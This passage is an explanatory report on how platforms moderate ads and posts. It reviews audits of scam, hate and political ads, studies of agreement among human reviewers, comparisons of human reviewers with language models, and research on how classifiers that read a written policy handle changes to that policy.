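In response, Google said it blocks more than 99% of violating ads before they run, and Meta said it removed over 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. TikTok said it was taking action against violations. These statements don't contradict BEUC's findings, because a platform could stop nearly all scam ads before they ran and still handle reports about the rest badly. The consumer groups also chose which ads to report, so their results cannot show what share of all scam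 ads reached the public.

During the Hungarian election, Meta removed 61% of the ads that Political Capital reported, usually responding within a day, compared with 29% of those the consumer groups reported. Political Capital was taking part in an emergency reporting scheme for elections under EU law, which may have got it faster attention. It was also reporting a different kind of violation. Google removed none of the 15 ads Political Capital sent it, though they were substantially the same as ones Meta had taken down. This is less conclusive than the case of the 30 versions, because two companies can reasonably interpret their own rules differently. The 15 ads promoted a government petition, and official information is not always political advertising under EU law.

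### An earlier audit with a much larger count

To estimate how much a platform misses, researchers need to know the total from which their cases came. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, got closer to this than any of the ad counts above. At the time, Facebook allowed political ads in most places as long as advertisers declared them. The researchers collected 33.8 million ads from July 2020 to February 2021, covering all 215,030 pages that had recently run a political ad. They then looked for undeclared political ads that had passed the initial review.

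Facebook flagged about 72,700 undeclared ads as political within 14 days of their first running. The researchers estimated that 32,487 of these really were political and 40,191 were not. Facebook missed another 116,963. That gives:

recall = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

precision = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45

Facebook missed most of the undeclared political ads that got past its first check, and more than half of the ads it flagged were false positives. Changing the threshold alone would probably not have fixed this, because reducing one kind of error would have increased the other.

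The researchers counted misses only on clearly political pages, which Facebook required to declare all their ads. This avoided many arguments about what counts as political, but the real number of misses was probably higher, since other pages run political ads too. The count of wrongful removals is less certain because the researchers labelled a sample of flagged US ads by hand, found that 55% were not political, and applied that rate to the whole world. Miss rates on clearly political pages differed widely between countries, at 0.85% in the US and as high as 45% elsewhere.

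This audit left out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, because the Ad Library did not list them. The recall of 0.22 therefore covers only Facebook's later checks. It also measures the systems Facebook had in 2020 and early 2021, under rules that have since changed.

### Hateful posts after five months

Posts are easier to sample than ads if a platform lets researchers collect all of them, as Twitter (now X) did until its change of ownership in late 2022. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 21 September 2022, which another team had collected about ten minutes after each one appeared.

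Tonneau and colleagues sampled 540,000 of the original tweets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, with additional English samples from the US, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three trained native speakers read each tweet and marked it as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. Each tweet received the label that the majority chose. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one of them marked as hateful.

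On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which amounted to about 225,000 tweets that day.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter's account suspensions explain the disappearance of 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Others were deleted individually, but the data do not distinguish tweets that Twitter took down from those that users deleted themselves. The share that Twitter removed was therefore somewhere between 8.6% and 20.4%, the total share missing.

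Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets that were not hateful, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the hateful tweets that disappeared therefore probably did so for reasons unrelated to the hate in them. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, so Twitter was evidently able to enforce some of its rules.

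Openly violent hate was no more likely to come down than other hate, nor were tweets that attracted more attention. Violent hate is rare enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. But several tweets calling for mass violence against particular groups were still online five months later, and disagreement over borderline cases can't explain why those stayed up.

Twitter changed hands about a month after the tweets appeared, so the five months cover two managements. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the earlier management, because its moderators stayed for roughly the first month and Twitter had not promptly removed even the most obvious violent hate. The study covers only text posted on one day on one platform. It also cannot show whether Twitter's software failed to detect a hateful tweet or detected it and took no action.

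The researchers then tested whether widely used hate speech classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, could do better. None could remove hate on its own without either missing much of it or taking down many innocent tweets. Many false alarms were insults that did not target a protected group. But the classifiers ranked tweets well. On average, half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so a person working down from the top of the list would find hate much faster than by reading at random.

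The researchers simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and moderators review them in that order. With the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, this system would have reduced exposure to hate by about a quarter, on average across the six languages with staffing data. They estimated exposure from likes, replies and shares in a tweet's first ten minutes.

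Preventing 80% would have cost more. English would have required an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or about $66 million a year based on its 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. German would have cost about $21 million, and all eight languages together 7.9% of revenue, or roughly $400 million. Tonneau and colleagues consider these estimates deliberately high because they assumed that three people would review every tweet, each at only 100 tweets an hour. For comparison, the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

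The study concludes that hate stays online because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. Its simulation supports the idea that more reviewers, guided by a classifier, could greatly reduce exposure to hate, but it assumes that those reviewers would act quickly and usually decide correctly. The study's own trained annotators, with the policy in front of them, agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral.

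## Would human reviewers have flagged what the systems passed?

In the South African test of December 2023, TikTok approved all 40 ads, which described women as vermin and called for them to be beaten and killed. TikTok told Global Witness that its automated system had "correctly flagged" the ads as possible violations, but that a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. The ads were plainly worded, and TikTok said it had moderators who spoke all four languages in the test.

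TikTok gave a similar account of the Irish test in June 2024. In a statement published by RTÉ, it said its systems had flagged all 16 election ads as possible breaches of its ban on political advertising, but one moderator had approved them. TikTok called this human error, retrained the moderator and changed how it reviews ads that may be political. The moderator's task should have been easy, because TikTok's ban covers any reference to an election. The moderator only had to notice that the ads were about voting, and did not need to know that the claims were false.

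TikTok's later explanations were less specific. In October 2024 it said that four ads in the US test were "incorrectly approved during the first stage of moderation", according to Fortune (2024). That stage could have involved software or a person. The next month Global Witness submitted 28 false election ads in Irish and English, including one that claimed people could vote on Facebook. The Journal's *TikTok approved 'obvious' election-related disinformation ads, including in Irish language* (2024) reports that TikTok approved 11. Global Witness said the falsehoods "should have been immediately clear to any human reviewer". TikTok agreed that all the ads broke its rules, but in the reply published in The Journal it did not say whether software or a person had approved them.

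Nobody outside TikTok can check these accounts, because that would require the log for each ad, with the software's score, the time a person opened the ad and the decision that person made. TikTok has some reason to prefer a story about one moderator, since retraining one person sounds simpler than repairing a system that reviews every ad. But that story also reflects badly on TikTok, which had to admit that a moderator had looked at calls to kill women and approved them.

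Later tests don't settle the question. TikTok stopped every ad that Global Witness submitted in the UK in 2024. That is consistent with TikTok's claim that it improved its practices after June, but by October it was approving false election ads again.

An approval notice looks the same whether it comes from software or a person. Timing rarely helps tell them apart. Meta and TikTok decided on the South African ads within 24 hours, which is long enough for either. Meta usually responds to these tests by saying that "both machines and people make mistakes", without saying which erred. Test-advertisement audits therefore measure a platform's whole review process, and blaming a classifier for the result is an inference.

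### Four different reviewers

Whether a human would flag an ad depends a great deal on what that person knows. A lay reader in Portugal would probably miss the politics in the Hungarian cartoon of the fox on the banks of the Tisza. A Hungarian who follows the news would recognise Tisza as the name of the opposition party, but might not know what Meta counts as a political ad.

A contractor who reviews ads has learned the rules but has a long queue and may not know Hungarian politics. A policy expert can look up the exact rule, find out who paid for the ad and ask a Hungarian colleague what the fox means.

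Contractors have to apply long rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words in Bluesky's published policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Reading Meta's policy once would take most people well over an hour, so a contractor has to rely largely on memory.

Pinterest makes a similar distinction among its reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a pyramid with policy writers at the top, then highly trained specialists, then experienced team leads, and at the bottom large teams of ordinary reviewers and the AI models. Because specialists' time is expensive, Pinterest has them label a reference set and measures everyone else against it.

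### How often do careful readers agree?

If two people apply the same rule to the same post and disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure on the same scale.

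The correction for chance matters because violations are rare. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), two annotators judged whether AI-generated images of anthropomorphic characters were hateful. They agreed on 96% of the images, but alpha was only 0.56. Most of the images were harmless, so two people labeling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 91% of the time.

When the two annotators disagreed, a third person decided, and chose "hateful" in about two-thirds of cases. Together, these figures imply that roughly half of the images finally labeled hateful had been passed by one of the first two annotators. A platform that relied on one such person would miss many hateful images.

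Even trained people often agree only moderately on what counts as hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues had tweets labelled by native speakers who had done similar work before and knew the local context. The researchers planted four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the batch to any annotator who missed them. Agreement on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral still reached a kappa of only 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

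Other recent studies found similar levels of disagreement. For *MexHat* (2026), two annotators sorted Mexican Spanish video clips into the same kinds of category and reached a kappa of 0.42. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), raters judged whether tweets were hate speech, answering yes, no or unsure. At least one rater said yes and another said no for 29% of the English tweets, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French.

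Annotators can also differ in how readily they apply a label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people looked for anti-immigrant content on TikTok. One applied the label to more than a third of the items, and the others to between 16% and 29%. On the 950 items that each had three annotators, agreement (alpha) was 0.43. If these annotators had been moderators, whether a post was flagged would have depended partly on who reviewed it.

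Clear instructions seem to help reviewers agree. Annotators for *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) had detailed guidelines, cultural training and English translations to discuss, and reached a kappa of 0.82 on 10,193 tweets. Majumdar and colleagues labelled Bluesky posts themselves and reached 0.81. Both groups answered a yes-or-no question about different material, so better guidance may not be the only reason for the higher scores. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Tian and colleagues point out that reviewers who agree with each other but not with the experts have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way.

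Agreement among Tonneau's annotators also varied widely by type of violation, averaging 0.71 across the eight languages for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. A fraudulent offer can read just like a genuine one, and the annotators had only the text. Human reviewers may therefore miss many scam ads for the same reason software does.

These disagreements don't excuse most of the approvals in the test-advertisement audits. The researchers chose extreme and clearly worded examples, and people tend to agree on those. In *AnimalFarm*, explicit details such as a noose or a slave market rarely led to disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues also found that annotators agreed most on the more extreme hate. Yet Twitter was no more likely to remove tweets the annotators had flagged with confidence than those they were less sure of, although the number of hateful tweets was too small to detect a modest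 difference.

### Language models compared with paid reviewers

Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos, compared six language models with its professional reviewers. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They scored each reviewer or model by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

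F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The professional reviewers scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. Most of the gap came from false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the unsuitable videos and the reviewers caught 97%, but its precision was 84%, compared with 98% for the reviewers. All six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". One reviewer mistakenly passed a clip about a fictional serial killer that every model had caught.

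This is the best result for human reviewers among the recent comparisons, but it is probably too favorable to them. A senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their finished reviews, and a checker who can see the first answer may tend to accept it. Much better models have also come out since. The reviewers cost $974 for the full set of videos, while one of the two best models cost $28.

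Human reviewers had a smaller advantage at Pinterest. Tian and colleagues tested people and models on adult content that specialists had already labelled, and reported each result as a difference from one ordinary reviewer. The table shows recall and the false positive rate, the share of innocent items that a reviewer flags.

| Reviewer | Recall, in percentage points | False positive rate, in percentage points |
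|---|---|---|
| One non-expert person | baseline | baseline |
| Majority of three people | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, prompt to limit false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 |

GPT-5 caught more violations than the human reviewer with one prompt and fewer with another. Comparing how many violations people and models catch is therefore of little use without also comparing how many innocent items each flags. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models were about as good as one non-expert, but not as good as the specialists. The majority of three people did better than one person on both measures, so colleagues must have been able to correct some of the lone reviewer's mistakes.

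Models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other on a vaguer rule, Bluesky's label for rude posts, which covers disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers relabelled 520 posts that Bluesky had marked as rude and 786 that it had left unlabelled. The human judgements, including Bluesky's, matched each other on 83% to 92% of posts, and the models matched them on 84% to 91%. Around 40% of the posts had the rude label, so chance accounts for much less of this agreement than of the 96% in *AnimalFarm*.

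Unlike these comparisons, a study by Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that a working platform had passed. The researchers took 1,000 Bluesky posts that had no moderation label but closely resembled posts that did. Two of them reviewed each post's text and images using Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled any disagreements. They judged that 34.6% of the posts should have had a label.

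That miss rate applies only to posts the researchers had picked as likely violations, not to Bluesky as a whole. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged that 2.7% broke the rules. Bluesky had caught only 12% of those, though it hadn't flagged any posts that followed the rules. Gemini 3.5, working from the published policy, caught 67%, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations. These percentages are rough because the sample contained so few violations.

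Bluesky labels nudity and graphic images automatically but relies on human moderators to label rudeness, intolerance and threats, so its misses can't all be blamed on software. A moderator may have read an unlabelled threat and passed it, or no moderator may have seen it. The researchers also lacked the non-public rules Bluesky gives its moderators, so some apparent misses may be differences of interpretation.

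### When outside experts reviewed the platforms' decisions

People in the European Union who disagree with a platform's decision can take it to an independent dispute body. At one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, a team reviews the content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds. Decisions took an average of 65 days from submission. These reviewers closely resemble the policy expert with plenty of time.

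From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and disagreed with 1,006 of them (70%), according to its *Transparency Report*. It also disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed.

| Policy area | Decisions to leave content up: overturned | Decisions to remove content: overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 36 of 45 (80%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
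| Violence and crime | 138 of 183 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Hate speech | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) | 35 of 77 (45%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 11 of 18 (61%) | 111 of 229 (48%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 29 of 79 (37%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| Misinformation | 96 of 310 (31%) | 0 of 12 |
| Restricted goods and services | 0 of 19 | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| All areas, including others | 63% | 52% |

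The report shows that experts could find more than a thousand decisions they considered wrong. Davies, in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, wrote that the report showed platforms "systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies", but it can't show how often platforms get such decisions wrong, because people chose which decisions to dispute.

Suppose a platform left up 10,000 reported posts and was right about 9,500 of them. If people disputed 200 of its 500 mistakes and 86 of its correct decisions, the experts would overturn 70% of the disputed decisions, even though the platform was wrong only 5% of the time. The true error rate could also be much higher than 5%, because most people whose reports fail may never hear of Appeals Centre Europe, let alone write to it.

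The disputes were heavily selected. Three campaign groups that specialise in hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes about content that had stayed up. The experts sided with the groups 68% of the time, with rates of 84% for digiQ in Slovakia and 64% for the "Never Again" Association in Poland. Vigilia Tech submitted for review hundreds of racist comments about a Champions League football match, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The experts had reviewed 20 by the time of the report and overturned Meta's decision on all of them.

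The platforms also influenced which cases the experts could review. In about two-thirds of the disputes over removed content, the platform never supplied it, so Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default and excluded those cases from the 52%.

In 427 of the hate speech cases, someone reported a post and then disputed the outcome, but the experts agreed with the platform that the post was allowed. For misinformation, the experts sided with the platform 69% of the time. People evidently report a good deal of content that the written policy permits. A lay reader's objection to an ad is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than an expert's, especially when the rule has detailed exceptions.

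The figures don't show whether software or a person made the original decisions, so the experts may have been correcting a classifier in some cases and a hurried contractor in others.

### Meta's claim that its AI does better

Meta reports that its newer AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. No model at Pinterest improved on a human reviewer by that much, and the prompts that caught more adult content than a human reviewer also flagged more innocent items. Both results could be right, because Meta was testing newer systems on a different kind of violation, and sellers of sex often use code words and emoji that an ordinary reviewer may not recognise.

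Meta doesn't give the sample size, say what counted as a mistake or explain who decided which posts broke the rule. It also doesn't say whether the AI and the review teams looked at the same posts. An AI system that read every post could catch twice as much as a team working through a queue, even if its judgement of each post were no better.

Some of Meta's other examples are violations that a person would be unlikely to notice. The company says its AI prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. It also says the new systems find 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

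If Meta's figures are right, its reviewers missed at least half of the solicitation that the AI found, which weakens the assumption that human reviewers would have flagged what the systems passed. The figures don't measure how well a policy expert given an hour would have done.

### Which human would have flagged the ads?

The assumption that humans would flag this content holds best for policy experts who can read the language or have help from someone who can. The companies agreed that the ads from Ethiopia, South Africa and Ireland broke the rules. But by then they knew that a campaign group had objected, which made the violations much easier to recognise than in a queue of ordinary ads.

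A native speaker with local knowledge would probably have flagged most of the plainly worded hate speech, even without reading the policy. They would be less reliable on political ads, because the rules differ between platforms and even an accurate reminder to vote might break them. A lay reader would recognise a death threat in a language they know, but eight of the 11 ads that TikTok approved in November 2024 were in Irish, which most people cannot read.

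There is little evidence that contract moderators would have flagged the test ads. The fairest test would be to mix those ads with ordinary ones and give them to working moderators at their normal pace, and none of these studies did that. The closest evidence is TikTok's own account of the South African test and the Irish test of June 2024, in which human moderators approved 56 ads that the software had flagged.

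## What is lost between the written policy and the classifier's decision?

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions never receives the policy text as input, so it learns a stand-in for the written policy. The stand-in can differ from the policy even if the engineers make no mistakes, because people have interpreted, shortened and applied the policy several times before training begins.

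### A tea advertisement, step by step

Suppose a platform has this rule: "Ads must not claim that a food or drink treats a health problem. Ads may mention general wellbeing." A tea shop submits an ad that reads, "Awake at 3 a.m. again? Drink our lime-blossom tea and sleep through every night."

The platform's policy writers would reject the tea ad because it promises to end sleeplessness, and someone with insomnia might buy the tea instead of seeing a doctor. But the rule does not define "health problem", and good sleep could count as general wellbeing, so a reader could reasonably approve the ad.

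Thousands of reviewers can't ask the policy writers about every ad, so the operational guidelines give them a simpler test. An ad breaks the rule if it names a health problem and states that the product relieves it. Reviewers can apply this test quickly and consistently, and it catches any ad that promises to cure insomnia. But the tea ad describes insomnia without naming it, so a reviewer who follows the guidelines exactly will approve an ad that the written policy would reject. The guidelines introduce this error before anyone has trained a classifier.

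Next, reviewers label 1,000 ads that describe sleeplessness in this indirect way, marking 950 as allowed and 50 as violating. Some of the 950 labels come from reviewers who checked the guidelines, and others from reviewers who had a few seconds, saw a cup of tea and clicked "allow". The 50 violating labels go against the guidelines but happen to match the published rule. Each label records only the verdict, so the engineers cannot tell which reviewers thought about their decision.

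Training then rewards the model for matching the labels. If the model can't distinguish these ads from one another, it must give them all roughly the same score, p. Standard training looks for the p that makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −50 ln(p) − 950 ln(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest at p = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05, so training treats the 50 labels that followed the published rule as noise. A more powerful model would not solve this, because it would only predict reviewers' clicks more accurately.

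After complaints, the platform rewrites its guidelines to cover ads that name or describe a health problem. Reviewers label 200 new ads of this kind, rejecting 150 and hastily approving 50. The old labels are now wrong. In the Spotify paper *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note that relabeling old data after such a revision is often impractical. The table shows what happens to the tea ad under the thresholds from the mango example, 0.70 for human review and 0.95 for rejection.

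| Labels used in training | Labelled violating | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old | 50 | 0.05 | Approved |
| 1,000 old and 200 new | 200 of 1,200 | 0.17 | Approved |
| 200 new | 150 of 200 | 0.75 | Sent to a reviewer |
| 200 new, after careful review | 200 of 200 | Close to 1 | Rejected |

The published rule is the same in every row. Throwing out the old labels fixes the classifier's decision on the tea ad but leaves engineers with far fewer examples, and the classifier may get worse at recognising other health claims. Engineers can instead give recent labels more weight, and a good model can learn something about tea ads from vitamin ads. Neither helps much if the reviewers' labels consistently depart from the rule.

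### Five hateful ads that Meta rejected as political

A classifier learns verdicts without the reasons behind them, so even a correct decision can be hard to interpret. In Ekō's German test, for example, Meta rejected five of the ten hateful ads as possibly political and none as hateful.

Swindle reports that the five ads X scheduled and Meta rejected included claims that Muslims were coming "to steal our democracy", that Jews were lying about climate change, that the Social Democratic Party wanted to admit 60 million Muslim immigrants and that leftists wanted open borders. The five that Meta approved included calls to sterilise, burn or gas immigrants and to set fire to synagogues. Meta seems to have stopped the ads with more obvious political vocabulary and passed some of the most violent ones. Ten ads are too few to be sure, but one would expect this pattern if Meta had screened them only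 for political topics.

The rejections are therefore weak evidence that Meta was enforcing its hate speech policy. Suppose a political check stops half of such ads, however hateful they are. If the platform also has a hate speech classifier that independently catches 90% of them, the platform will reject 95%. If the classifier catches none, the platform will still reject 50%. A rejection is less than twice as likely with the good classifier as with the useless one. A rejection for hate speech would be much stronger evidence, because the useless classifier would never produce one.

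The reason for a rejection also affects whether the same content would be blocked again. At the time, an advertiser in Germany could run political ads after confirming its identity. If a verified advertiser had submitted the same five ads, the political check might have let them through, leaving only the hate speech check to stop them. Someone could also have published the same words as an ordinary post, which the rules for political ads don't cover.

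A platform may run several classifiers and tell the advertiser about only one of the rules an ad broke. Meta's hate speech classifier might therefore also have flagged some of the five rejected ads, but it evidently did not stop the five that Meta approved.

Researchers can seldom work out from public records which policy clause a platform applied to a piece of content, or whether it was the right one. EU law requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database when they restrict content. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of these statements refer to the platform's own terms and not to a law. Each statement carries one of 17 broad, overlapping categories. Nudity, for example, appears under a catch-all category for other violations of the platform's terms. The database also leaves out the content itself.

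### Why a ban on political ads is hard to write

Meta's political check enforced a vaguer rule than the one against hate speech. A call to burn people is hateful whoever pays for it, but whether an ad is political often depends on facts that do not appear in the ad, such as who paid for it.

A platform could define political ads by subject, such as elections, health care and climate, but that would catch a hospital's fundraising appeal and a shop's ad for solar panels that mentions carbon emissions. It could instead define them by advertiser and ban ads from parties and candidates, but that would miss front groups and anonymous pages like those that advertised in Hungary. A ban on ads intended to influence a vote comes closest to what most people mean by "political", but to apply it, a reviewer would need to know who paid for the ad and why.

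Whether an ad is political also depends on when it runs. "Fix the bridge" could be an engineering firm's slogan in March and a candidate's in April. Guidelines tend to replace such judgments with signs that are easier to check, such as a party's name or a politician's face. A classifier trained on the resulting labels may learn to recognise names and faces, and so flag a bookshop's ad for a president's biography but miss a political ad that features a cartoon fox. The earlier audit of Facebook's political ads found many errors of both kinds.

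### Giving the policy to the model

Palla and colleagues use the term "policy-as-prompt" for the newer method, in which a language model works from the policy text itself.

One such model is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download. In OpenAI's example, a video game forum writes its own rule about posts on cheating. The forum could test the rule on some posts and revise the wording as needed.

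OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, and the model from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model scored 32.5%.

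The models' accuracy on any one policy may be higher than these scores. A model that got each of ten policies right 92.6% of the time, independently, would get all ten right about 46% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. On two public collections of labelled text, both safeguard models reached F1 scores of about 83% on one and 79% to 80% on the other.

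OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reads the policy. Such classifiers also take much less compute to run, so OpenAI uses small, fast ones to choose which content its internal policy-reading model should examine. This brings back part of the original problem, because if the small classifier gives the tea ad a low score, the policy-reading model will never receive it.

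More detailed policies seem to help. In a study of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues first gave models only Bluesky's short definitions of its labels, then added the general principles behind them and detailed rules from Hive, the company whose software applies some of the labels. The detailed rules cut the share of posts that models flagged roughly in half and improved F1 by as much as 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of posts.

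Specialised safety models did worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the same sample with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model it is based on scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training on one set of rules apparently made the model worse at applying another.

### Does the verdict change when the policy does?

A model can score well by recognising content that most policies forbid, even if its decisions depend little on the specific policy it was given. Researchers test for this by changing the policy while keeping the content the same.

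In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 265 images with an average of about eight policies. A picture of a naked body might be acceptable under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for a family app. They then tested models on pairs of cases with the same image but different correct verdicts, and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that ignored the policy could get one case in every pair right and still score zero.

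| Model | Single verdicts correct | Both verdicts in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| Human reviewers | 89.0% | Not reported |

Llama Guard almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own small model, did much better after training on matched pairs in which one policy allowed an image and another blocked it. It scored 70.4% on policies left out of its training, so the weakness comes at least partly from how developers train these models. Newer versions of the commercial models have come out since this test.

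*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a known rule, removed only that rule from the list, and had the model classify the content again. The content was now permitted, so the model should have switched to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%.

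In *Alignment Inertia* (2026), Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei of eBay asked two small open models to allow or remove content without giving them a policy. They then supplied a policy that was stricter or more lenient than the models' own tendencies and counted how often the verdict changed. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 10% to 80%. When told to remove contested or unverified medical claims, Llama 3.1 changed its verdict on only 10.2% of the medical claims it had previously allowed, the lowest rate in the study.

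These figures probably overstate how often the models failed to apply the stricter policy. The researchers counted everything a model had originally allowed as conflicting with that policy, including content that the policy also allows. A model that correctly allowed a well-supported medical claim was therefore counted as failing to follow its instructions. For example, after the researchers trained Llama further on a stricter hate speech rule, it changed at least 75% of its verdicts on posts that the dataset marks as hateful or offensive, but 5% on posts marked as neither, which the rule did not require it to remove.

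### Rewording the rule and moving the exceptions

If two versions of a policy mean the same thing, a model should give the same verdicts under both. Palla and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on a dataset of 2,115 labelled playlist requests. They rewrote the policy in several styles, keeping the meaning as close as they could. Accuracy was highest with a version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy version.

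Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, averaged 78.90% and 78.97% accuracy but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that checked only the average would conclude that the change had made no difference, even though some users' requests had gone from accepted to refused.

Some variation occurs even when nothing changes, because language models do not always repeat their answers. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this separately:

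excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the same prompt runs again

One study tested how rewording a policy affects models that judge whether AI agents have behaved safely. This task differs from reviewing ads, but both apply a written policy to a case. Three people checked that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning. Across four small commercial models, the excess flip rate reached 9.1%. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front caused the most trouble for three of the four models.

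The same models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, nearly always in the expected direction. So the models responded to both the policy's meaning and its layout. A larger model, GPT-5.6, showed no excess verdict changes under the rewordings that preserved the meaning, which suggests this problem may shrink as platforms adopt stronger models.

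Older small models can be very sensitive to how the instructions are worded and which letters stand for each answer. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions cut Llama 3.1's false alarm rate on one test from 97% to 49%. Gemma 2 went from flagging too much to missing 46% of violations on another test when the researchers swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag".

Exceptions are also difficult because adding one to a policy can lower the violation scores of content it doesn't cover. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. A sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation was added to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also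 fell by 0.06 for abusive ones.

The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but Chance and Chang attribute this to generally lower scores for posts, not to a better understanding of them. Scores fell more for reclaimed uses, which suggests that the exception had some specific effect. But it also brought abusive posts closer to approval, much as a higher threshold would have.

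Majumdar and colleagues found that models given the same policy also differed in how they applied its exceptions. When Gemma 4 labelled a post as rude and Qwen 3.5 considered it acceptable, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness while Qwen cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in cases where the models disagreed, and agreement between the two was low, with a kappa of 0.27. The policy may not determine a single right answer in many of these cases.

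### Does this solve the label problem?

Rules are easier to change when a language model applies the written policy. In the tea example, the platform had to collect new labels and decide what to do with 1,000 outdated ones. With a language model, it could change "names a health problem" to "names or describes a health problem" and apply the new wording the same day. Policy writers can also read the policy given to the model, unlike the rule implied by a million labels, and correct any wording that is too narrow.

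Labels are still used, though. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching experts' correct judgements, so the model learned from people how to interpret a policy. Before Meta uses one of its newer AI systems for enforcement, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers misread a rule in the same way, a model that applies it correctly will appear wrong.

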